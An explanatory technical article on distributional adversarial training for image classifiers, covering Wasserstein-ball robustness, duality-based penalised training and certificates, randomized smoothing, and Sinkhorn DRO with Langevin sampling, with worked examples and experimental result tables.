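# Distributional adversarial training and energy-based attacks

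## Single perturbations, shifted distributions and the Wasserstein ball

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, on inputs that an adversary has altered to make the model fail. The adversary is a procedure inside the training loop. In ordinary adversarial training, it treats each image separately and can change each one by up to the same small amount. Distributional adversarial training gives the adversary one budget for the whole dataset, so it can change some images a lot and others hardly at all. Most work measures that budget with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another.

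The approach dates from 2017, when two papers written in parallel connected adversarial training to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), an older field concerned with finding decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in some set. They were Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

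### Attacking one image at a time

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of $y$. People ultimately care about the number of errors, but that number is flat almost everywhere as a function of the pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy therefore serves as a surrogate loss.

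An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong although it differs imperceptibly from one that the classifier gets right. "Imperceptibly" is hard to pin down, so the field replaces it with a number. In the formulation of Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, the altered image $x'$ must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the attacker solves

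$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x',y;\theta).$$

The norm is most often $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, or $\ell_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step answer in 2015, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

The motivation comes from linear models. There each pixel contributes to the score separately, so the best attack under an $\ell_\infty$ limit pushes every pixel as far as it may go in whichever direction hurts, and ends in a corner of the allowed cube. A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough cube it is often close. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\tau$ and, whenever the image leaves the allowed region, returns it to the nearest allowed point:

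$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x^k,y;\theta))\big).$$

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ just clips each pixel.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training problem. Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the data distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y;\theta)\Big].$$

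In practice, the trainer draws a small batch of images, runs PGD on them with $\theta$ held fixed, then takes a gradient step on $\theta$ using the altered images. PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum, and Sinha and colleagues prove that doing so is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the standard units that output zero for any negative input. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under the worst allowed attack), so a poor defence can look good when tested with a weak attack.

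TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a variant that separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\Big],$$

where $L$ compares the network's output with a label or with another output. The first term rewards correct answers on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change of answer between $x$ and $x'$, whether or not the answer on $x$ was right, and $\beta$ sets the weight of stability against accuracy.

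Researchers mostly measure pointwise robustness with two tools, AutoAttack and RobustBench. AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, is a fixed ensemble of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. RobustBench is a library of trained networks with a public leaderboard that ranks them by their accuracy under standard attacks, mainly AutoAttack. A network's rank is evidence of its robustness to adversaries who give every image the same budget $\varepsilon$, and may not hold against an adversary who can shift budget between images.

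### Moving a whole distribution

To define that second adversary one needs a distance between distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a long survey of the field, uses the standard picture of two piles of sand. A transport plan is an instruction for turning one pile into the other: for each starting point, it lists what share of the sand there goes to which destination. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs (start, end) whose first marginal is $P$ and whose second is the target $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan when moving a unit of mass over a distance $d$ costs $d^p$:

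$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As $p$ grows, long moves carry more weight. In the limit $p=\infty$, only the longest move matters, so $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest distance $t$ such that some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass further than $t$.

Here a data point $z$ is an image together with its label, and this raises a difficulty. If labels could move, the cheapest way to raise the loss would be to leave the cat alone and relabel it "dog". Sinha and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both rule that out by making the change infinitely expensive:

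$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any plan with finite cost then leaves every label unchanged. The set-up involves two separate choices of exponent. The norm inside $d$ controls how the adversary may spread a change over the pixels of one image, and $p$ controls how it may spread changes across images.

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$, and distributionally robust training solves

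$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Other distances between distributions could be used in the same way, but many are useless for this purpose. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a dataset, for instance, contains only reweightings of the dataset's images. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over images outside the dataset, including adversarial examples.

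### The same radius, two adversaries

When $p=\infty$, the distributional problem is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training. Any $Q$ in the $W_\infty$ ball can be produced by a plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, so whatever starts at $x$ ends up within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where its loss cannot exceed the pointwise maximum. Averaging over $x$ shows that the expected loss under $Q$ is at most the adversarial training loss. Conversely, moving every image to its own worst point within $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution that lies in the ball and attains that loss. Weigand and colleagues prove the technical step, that all these worst points can be chosen at once in a measurable way. The equivalence can fail if the distance is badly behaved. In *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) construct a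 discontinuous metric on the unit square for which the distributional worst case is 1 but the pointwise formula gives 0. Ordinary norms on images do not have this problem.

For finite $p$ the distributional adversary is at least as strong. This is the main theoretical result of Staib and Jegelka: for any fixed $\theta$ and any $p\ge 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y;\theta)\Big]\ \le\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

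A pointwise attack moves each image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the average of $d^p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$, and the attacked distribution lies in the $W_p$ ball. The distributional adversary can therefore copy any pointwise attack, and it has other options too. This also follows from how the balls are nested. $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, so for a fixed radius the balls shrink, and the $W_\infty$ ball sits inside all the others.

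On a finite dataset of $n$ images the extra options take a simple form. Up to a small error, the worst distribution comes from moving the images jointly, subject to a limit on the average:

$$\max_{x_1',\dots,x_n'}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i',y_i;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i'-x_i\|^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

The error arises because the exact optimum may split one image's weight between two destinations, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

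A toy case shows how much the pooling can matter. Take four images of equal weight, all classified correctly, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from their nearest misclassified point. A pointwise adversary with $\varepsilon=2.5$ flips the first two and leaves 50% accuracy. Under $W_2$ with the same radius, the average squared movement can be at most $2.5^2=6.25$, so the four images share a total of 25. Flipping the three nearest uses $1+4+9=14$ and leaves 11, but the fourth needs 36. If an image's weight can't be split, accuracy therefore falls to 25%.

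Both adversaries start with the same nominal allowance of 6.25 per image, but the pointwise adversary wastes most of it because it cannot transfer surplus between images. The image at distance 1 needs only 1, and the remaining 5.25 cannot go towards the image at distance 3, which needs 9. The next table gives the smallest budget that each adversary needs.

| Images flipped | Accuracy left | Pointwise budget needed | $W_2$ budget needed (whole images) |
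|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0% | 6 | 3.54 |

The example also shows the two adversaries converging as $p$ grows. For general $p$, the total allowance is $4\times 2.5^p$ and three flips require $1+2^p+3^p$. At $p=7$, three flips require 2,316 of an allowance of about 2,441, so the distributional adversary can still make the third flip. At $p=8$, they require 6,818 and the allowance is about 6,104, so it can make only two, the same as the pointwise adversary.

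Any upper bound on a model's loss against the distributional adversary therefore also holds against the pointwise adversary of the same radius. Staib and Jegelka hope to extend this guarantee to images outside the training set. If the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training sample, then by the triangle inequality, training with radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ controls the loss under pointwise attacks of size $\varepsilon_2$ on the true distribution. The argument is correct but unlikely to give useful bounds for images. In high dimension, the empirical distribution approaches the true one very slowly as the sample grows, so $\varepsilon_1$ would probably be much larger than any imperceptible $\varepsilon_2$.

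Their experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. They trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an algorithm that stores a budget for each training image, starts every budget at 0.1, and reallocates the budgets within each batch. As the theory predicts, when $p$ rose from 2 to 7 the budgets clustered around 0.1 and the test error came to resemble that of one-step adversarial training. But when they attacked the trained networks with a 15-step pointwise attack, the network trained with plain iterated adversarial training did best. The ordering was the same under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

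Staib and Jegelka suggest two explanations: their algorithm may not have reached the optimum, or the model may have given up some pointwise robustness to cope with the stronger adversary. The second would not be surprising, since every test attack was pointwise and the plain method trains against pointwise attacks. The inequality above compares two adversaries facing the same fixed model, so it does not imply that training against the stronger one produces a model that does better against the weaker one, and training is always approximate.

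### Trading the budget for a price

The inner problem, a maximum over all distributions in a ball, looks hopeless to compute: the set is infinite-dimensional and the budget ties all the images together. Most of the theory gets around this with a duality formula. Write $z=(x,y)$ for a labelled image and keep the infinite cost on changing labels. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ and finite $p$,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z;\theta)]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z';\theta)-\gamma\,d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

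(Strictly, the left side is a supremum, since no single distribution need attain it.)

The left side is the worst expected loss in the ball. The right side replaces the limit on total transport cost with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost. For each data point $z$, the inner supremum is taken over altered points $z'$ and gives the largest loss after subtracting this penalty. Each image has its own maximisation, independent of the rest, and the expectation averages the results over the unaltered data. The term $\gamma\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty rate multiplied by the whole transport budget. The outer minimum is over the single number $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ increases, the suprema shrink and the budget term grows, so the best value lies somewhere in between.

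Papers use "radius" for different quantities. Sinha and colleagues write the budget term as $\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ bounds the transport cost itself, so with squared distances their $\rho$ is $\varepsilon^2$ in the notation used here.

Zhang and colleagues give the shortest explanation of why a penalty on transport cost can replace a limit on it. The worst-case loss is a function of the adversary's transport budget, and it never decreases, because a larger budget never hurts the adversary. It is also concave, because the adversary can apply one plan to half the mass and another to the other half, which averages both the costs and the losses. A concave curve is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, so its height at a given budget is the minimum, over all slopes $\gamma$, of $\gamma$ times the budget plus the intercept of the tangent with that slope. That intercept is the maximum of the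 loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost, with no limit on the cost. Without a limit, nothing links the images, so the problem separates into one maximisation per image.

Earlier proofs either restricted the loss or the data, or were much longer. This proof requires only that the maximum and the expectation can be swapped, which holds for Wasserstein distances of finite order in every ordinary setting.

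We can apply the formula to the four images with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Flipping an image at distance $d$ raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of $\gamma d^2$, so the adversary flips it whenever $\gamma d^2<1$. With $\gamma=1/20$, it flips the images at distances 1, 2 and 3, for net gains of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and leaves the fourth alone. The average net gain over all four images is 0.575 and the budget term is $6.25/20=0.3125$, for a total of 0.8875. No attack within the $W_2$ budget of 2.5 can therefore push the error rate above 88.75%. Any $\gamma\ge 0$ gives a valid upper bound, and minimising over $\gamma$ gives the tightest one.

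The formula does not make the individual maximisations any easier. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that the reduction to one number helps only if one can compute the averaged suprema. For a neural network, $\ell(z';\theta)$ is not concave in the pixels, so a gradient method may stop at a local maximum. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, however, the penalty term makes the objective concave, with a single peak. Sinha and colleagues base their training method on this and fix $\gamma$ in advance. Staib and Jegelka object that no closed formula gives the $\gamma$ that matches a desired $\varepsilon$, so one learns the radius only after fixing $\gamma$.

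### Two uses of energy

Part of this literature describes attacks in terms of energy, a word it uses in two senses. In one, the energy belongs to a whole distribution. Weigand and colleagues define the energy of a distribution $Q$ as its negative expected loss, $\mathcal{E}(Q)=-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, and treat an attack as a flow that changes $Q$ to lower this energy. For smooth losses under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they prove that the iterates of the sign-gradient attack approach such a flow as the step size goes to zero, at least along a subsequence of step sizes. In computation, a finite set of samples, or particles, represents $Q$. Adding terms to $\mathcal{E}$, such as one that depends on pairs of samples, makes the movement of each image depend on the positions of the others.

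In the other meaning, the energy is defined for a single input. A function $E(x)$ assigns a number to every possible image, and the corresponding Gibbs distribution has density proportional to $\exp(-E(x)/T)$, where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply it concentrates on low energies. If $E$ is minus the loss, high-loss images near the original become more likely, and an adversary can sample from them, whereas PGD returns a single point. If $E$ comes from the classifier's own scores, the same formula turns the classifier into a model of what images look like.

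## Penalised Wasserstein training with a certificate

Sinha and colleagues wanted to train neural networks with a provable guarantee on their worst-case loss. They considered the problem intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary budget ε, so they fixed the penalty γ instead, which can make the adversary's problem easy to solve. They then measured how far the adversary had moved the data.

### The robust surrogate and the training loop

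Fixing γ removes the outer minimum from the duality formula, and the budget term becomes a constant that has no effect on which θ is best. What remains to minimise is the average over the data of

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z;\theta)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

which Sinha and colleagues call the robust surrogate. Here $c$ is the transport cost, which in their image experiments is the squared Euclidean distance between two images with the same label. The surrogate is never smaller than the ordinary loss, because the adversary can always leave $z_0$ where it is.

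Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a labelled image $z_0$ from the training data.
2. Starting at $z_0$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(z;\theta)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ and call the end point $\hat z$.
3. Take a gradient step on θ to lower $\ell(\hat z;\theta)$, holding $\hat z$ fixed.

Step 3 holds the worst point fixed, although it depends on θ. This is harmless at an exact maximum because the objective is flat in $z$ there, so a small shift of the worst point doesn't change the surrogate to first order.

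The loop is much like PGD training, but PGD clips every image back to the same radius, whereas here the penalty pulls an image back harder the further it moves. An image whose loss rises steeply therefore moves further than one whose loss is nearly flat. The loop handles each image separately, but because the penalty weight γ is the same for all of them, the movement still goes where it raises the loss most.

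### Why a high price makes the attack easy

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction. With the cost $\tfrac12\|z-z_0\|^2$, the penalty term curves downwards at rate $\gamma$ in every direction, so the loss plus the penalty curves downwards at a rate of at least $\gamma-L$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, this sum is strongly concave, and each step of gradient ascent reduces the distance to its maximum by a constant factor.

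The argument requires a finite $L$, which ReLU networks don't have because the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. For example, take a single unit with loss $\max(0,z)$, cost $(z-z_0)^2/2$, γ = 2 and $z_0=-0.1$. The gradient at $z_0$ is zero, so gradient ascent never leaves the starting point and the objective stays at 0. The true maximum is at $z=0.4$, where the objective is $0.4-0.25=0.15$. A larger γ narrows the range of starting points where this happens but doesn't eliminate it. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve that joins the straight half smoothly.

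Their convergence theorem covers losses that are smooth in both the image and the parameters but need not be convex in the parameters. Let $F(\theta)$ be the mean surrogate, and suppose the inner ascent always gets within δ of its maximum. After $T$ steps of a suitable constant size,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\delta .$$

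Here Δ is how far $F$ starts above its minimum, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the stochastic gradient, $L_{\theta z}$ measures how fast the parameter gradient changes as the image changes, and $L_\phi$ is the smoothness constant of the surrogate in θ. The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a nonconvex problem. The second comes from imperfect attacks and doesn't depend on $T$. Both terms grow as γ decreases towards $L$, since $L_\phi$ also contains a term in $1/(\gamma-L)$. The theorem guarantees an approximately stationary point of the robust objective, which for a deep network may not be the minimum.

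### What a fixed γ leaves open

A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. Let the loss be $Lz^2/2$ and the cost $(z-z_0)^2/2$. Setting the derivative of $Lz^2/2-\gamma(z-z_0)^2/2$ to zero gives the worst point

$$z^\star=\frac{\gamma z_0}{\gamma-L}.$$

For $L=1$, the worst point is $2z_0$ at γ = 2 and $5z_0$ at γ = 1.25. Lowering γ by 37.5% therefore quadruples the distance moved, from $z_0$ to $4z_0$, and multiplies the transport cost by sixteen. At γ = 1 or below, there is no finite worst point (unless $z_0=0$ and γ = 1), because the loss grows faster than the penalty.

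The distance also depends on $L$, which for a network changes during training. If training flattens the loss so that $L$ falls from 1 to 0.5 while γ stays at 2, the worst point moves from $2z_0$ to $1.33z_0$, and the adversary moves the point only a third as far. So the same γ can mean a strong adversary early in training and a weak one later. The distance is also proportional to $z_0$, so it depends on the scale of the data. Averaging the transport cost of the adversary's moves in a finished run gives the budget. Later methods learn γ along with the network, or avoid duality by approximating the worst case to first order for small budgets.

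### The certificate

The duality formula shows that γρ plus the expected surrogate under $P$ bounds the worst expected loss at any transport cost ρ. This holds whether or not ρ matches γ, so knowing the budget only afterwards is not a serious drawback.

The true distribution $P$ is unknown, so Sinha and colleagues replace the expectation under $P$ with the average over the $n$ training points and add a sampling error. For bounded losses they prove that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ and for all θ, ρ and γ at once,

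$$\max_{Q:\,\text{cost}(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z;\theta)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The first two terms are tight when ρ equals the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training set. Their sum then equals the loss on the attacked training points, whose distribution lies inside the ball. For other values of ρ, the certificate is valid but loose. The table shows this in the one-dimensional case with $L=1$, a mean squared $z_0$ of 1, and no sampling error. Here ε is the root-mean-square move, so $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$.

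| ε | True worst loss | Certificate, γ = 2 | Certificate, γ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 17 | 12.5 |

Each certificate is a straight line in ρ that touches the true curve at the budget its γ produces.

The certificate's bound on the cross-entropy also bounds the error rate, which is what users normally care about. A classifier that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy on that image is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.69. For example, a certified loss of 0.07 would rule out error rates above about 10%.

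The sampling error is the weak part of the certificate. It depends on covering numbers, which count the functions needed to approximate everything the network can represent. For a network with $d$ parameters and $n$ training images, it scales like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Deep networks often have more parameters than training images, so this term can exceed any loss of practical interest. Sinha and colleagues accept that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit the term when they plot their certificates.

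The paper also gives a version of the certificate with no sampling error. For a particular set of test images, γρ plus the average of the surrogate over them bounds the worst loss on those images, under a distributional attack and under a pointwise attack of the same radius. This guarantee is useful but narrower, because it covers only those images with their assigned labels. It also requires the true supremum of the inner problem, so the computed number may be too low wherever that problem is not concave.

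### Experiments at small budgets

The first test uses points drawn from a Gaussian in the plane and labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Sinha and colleagues delete the points near the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points are inside, so a distributional adversary can raise the loss most by pushing inner points outwards, and a robust boundary should sit towards the outer edge of the gap. The networks have two hidden layers, of four and two units. At γ = 2, penalised training moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or one-step adversarial training did. The boundary was nearly symmetric around the centre with ELUs, for which γ = 2 makes the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, but it was still lopsided with ReLUs.

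The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network with ELUs, 15 steps of inner ascent, and γ set to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. The competing methods (one-step, iterated and PGD training) used the radius that resulted from the penalised run. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images, so the comparison depends on their accuracy under attack. The penalised network made the fewest errors under PGD attacks in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, although it had trained only with the Euclidean cost. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training points. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

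This result is better than Staib and Jegelka's on the same dataset, where PGD-style training beat their distributional method. The two papers use different algorithms and budgets, so they don't directly contradict each other. Sinha and colleagues' attacks all follow gradients and stop after 15 steps, and a stronger attack could change the ranking.

The third experiment is in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a program learns the long-run value of each action in each state, and the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The adversary shifts the state that follows each action towards states with low reward, with a penalty on the size of the shift, weighted by γ. Sinha and colleagues trained one agent with the adversary and one without, then tested both in altered environments, where they doubled or halved the pole's mass and length and made gravity five times stronger or weaker.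 Episodes end after 400 steps or when the pole falls. Both agents averaged 400 steps in all three easier environments.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, and they were measured under a real change in the environment, which is closer to what distributional robustness is meant for than a pixel attack is. However, the comparison included no other robust method. One-step adversarial training was left out because the radius of the Wasserstein ball changes with the agent's policy, so there was no equivalent ε to give it.

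### Where the method falls behind

When Sinha and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with γ halved, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and the differences between the methods became less clear. They also compared their Euclidean training with PGD and related methods trained for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At the larger training budget, their network was still better than the others on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They conclude that at large budgets their approach is a heuristic, as the other methods are.

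Switching to an $\ell_\infty$ cost does not fix this. The squared $\ell_\infty$ distance depends only on the pixel that changed most, so subtracting it adds no downward curvature in most directions, and the concavity argument fails however large γ is. Experiments with a different inner algorithm for this cost showed similar trends.

Later work mostly attacks the two conditions that the theory needs, smooth activations and a γ above $L$.

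### Noise in place of smooth activations

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, get the smoothness from random noise. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to its input many times and averages the predictions, which blurs any kinks. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most $2M/\sigma^2$, whatever activations the network uses. The surrogate becomes

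$$\sup_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell(x+\zeta;\theta)-\gamma\,c(x+\zeta,x_0)\big],$$

and γρ plus its mean again bounds the worst-case loss. The training loop is the same as before except that each ascent step averages the gradient over several noise draws, four by default.

Not having to use ELUs seems to help. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, their ReLU network kept 64.7% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 1, against 54.7% for the same architecture with ELUs. On ELU networks, their method was also more accurate than that of Sinha and colleagues at every γ they tried.

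The next table gives their results for γ = 1.5 under a 20-step PGD attack, with ε = 0.92 on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv is an earlier method that combines smoothing with adversarial training.

| Training | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.14% | 0.88% | 91.90% |
| TRADES | 98.14% | 50.43% | 79.53% |
| SmoothAdv | 98.26% | 48.71% | 80.06% |
| Yang and colleagues | 98.29% | 66.93% | 85.44% |

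The MNIST differences are tiny. The CIFAR-10 gain of 16 points over TRADES is large, and a 100-step attack only lowered the 66.93% to 66.73%, but other results give reasons to distrust it. PGD training that worked would not leave 0.88% accuracy, so that baseline was probably misconfigured. The tests of how many noise draws to use are more worrying. With one draw per step and eight ascent steps, one network kept 80.5% accuracy at radius 1 and 73.7% at radius 1.75. With four draws, which should give the training adversary better gradients, the figures were 62.5% and 37.6%. The noise may sometimes confuse the test attack, making the network look more robust than it is. Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't settle it.

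The guarantee doesn't cover these experiments either. With σ = 0.1 the smoothness bound is $200M$, while the experiments use far smaller values of γ, between 0.25 and 5. A γ above the bound is sufficient for the inner problem to be concave but not necessary, so the problem might have been concave anyway. The noise also adds to the Wasserstein distance. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, it adds $3072\times0.01\approx31$ to the squared distance, whereas ε = 0.92 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.85. The reported ε apparently excludes the noise, so it is not the radius in the theorem.

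### Sinkhorn DRO: sampling the worst case

Another way to relax the condition on γ is to change what the adversary is looking for. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes it expensive to send all the mass from one image to a single point. The adversary now spreads each training image $x_i$ over a cloud of altered images with density

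$$q(z\mid x_i)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z;\theta)-\gamma\,c(z,x_i)}{\gamma\kappa}\Big),$$

where κ is the weight on entropy (the papers write ε for it). This is a Gibbs distribution with temperature γκ, and its score is the quantity that Sinha and colleagues maximise. As κ goes to zero the cloud shrinks to their worst point. In the one-dimensional case the cloud is a Gaussian centred on the old worst point $\gamma z_0/(\gamma-L)$, with variance $\gamma\kappa/(\gamma-L)$. For $L=1$, the variance is 2κ at γ = 2 and 5κ at γ = 1.25.

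Wang, Gao and Xie solve the dual problem, in which the supremum becomes a soft maximum:

$$\gamma\kappa\,\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(x_i,\kappa I)}\Big[\exp\big(\ell(z;\theta)/(\gamma\kappa)\big)\Big],$$

for the cost $\tfrac12\|z-x_i\|^2$. One can estimate this by adding Gaussian noise to the image and averaging, with no ascent at all. Their guarantees require a loss that is bounded and convex in the parameters, and their image experiments train only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, its error rose more slowly with attack strength than that of ordinary training or of a Kullback–Leibler version. They did not include Wasserstein DRO in that comparison, because the gradient heuristics they tried for it were slow and gave poor classifiers.

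In December 2025, Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, returned to the cloud itself and drew samples from it with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with fresh noise at every step:

$$z\leftarrow z+\tau\Big(\tfrac1\gamma\nabla_z\ell(z;\theta)-(z-x_i)\Big)+\sqrt{2\tau\kappa}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Without the last term, the noise, this is the inner loop of Sinha and colleagues. The noise lets a sample escape a local maximum, so convergence no longer depends on strong concavity. For example, a smooth loss whose values span a range of at most $B$ is sufficient.

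That condition is much milder, but the bound on the number of training steps can be very large. The convergence rate constant in Wang's theorem contains the factor $\exp(-4B/(\gamma\kappa))$. With γ = 20 and κ = 0.1, which Wang uses to generate example images, and a loss range of 5, the factor is about 1/22,000, and the bound grows at least as fast as its inverse. Wang also gives a variant that needs less computation, which keeps samples for each image from one round to the next and moves them by one Langevin step at a time. The proof for this variant assumes infinitely many samples per image.

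Wang's experiments reuse the MNIST architecture of Sinha and colleagues and hold the average perturbation to 4% of the average image norm. On MNIST, Sinkhorn training had a lower error than Wasserstein training at every attack strength. The best κ was 0.1 for weak attacks and 1 for stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, κ = 0.01 already improved on the Wasserstein baseline, but κ = 1, which had worked best against stronger attacks on MNIST, reduced clean accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

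Xu and Zhu (2025) developed a similar sampler at the same time and reported experimental results in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their second variant adds a birth–death step, which copies samples in high-scoring regions and deletes others. The table gives the percentage test error under $\ell_2$ PGD attacks. The attack strength, on the paper's own scale, is 0.075 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

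| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 27.44 | 6.35 | 55.38 |
| Penalised Wasserstein (Sinha and colleagues) | 0.98 | 29.22 | 6.27 | 47.76 |
| Sinkhorn, dual | 1.00 | 24.20 | 14.12 | 25.33 |
| Sinkhorn, Langevin | 0.92 | 21.57 | 12.09 | 21.81 |
| Sinkhorn, Langevin with birth–death | 0.92 | 20.81 | 11.10 | 20.63 |

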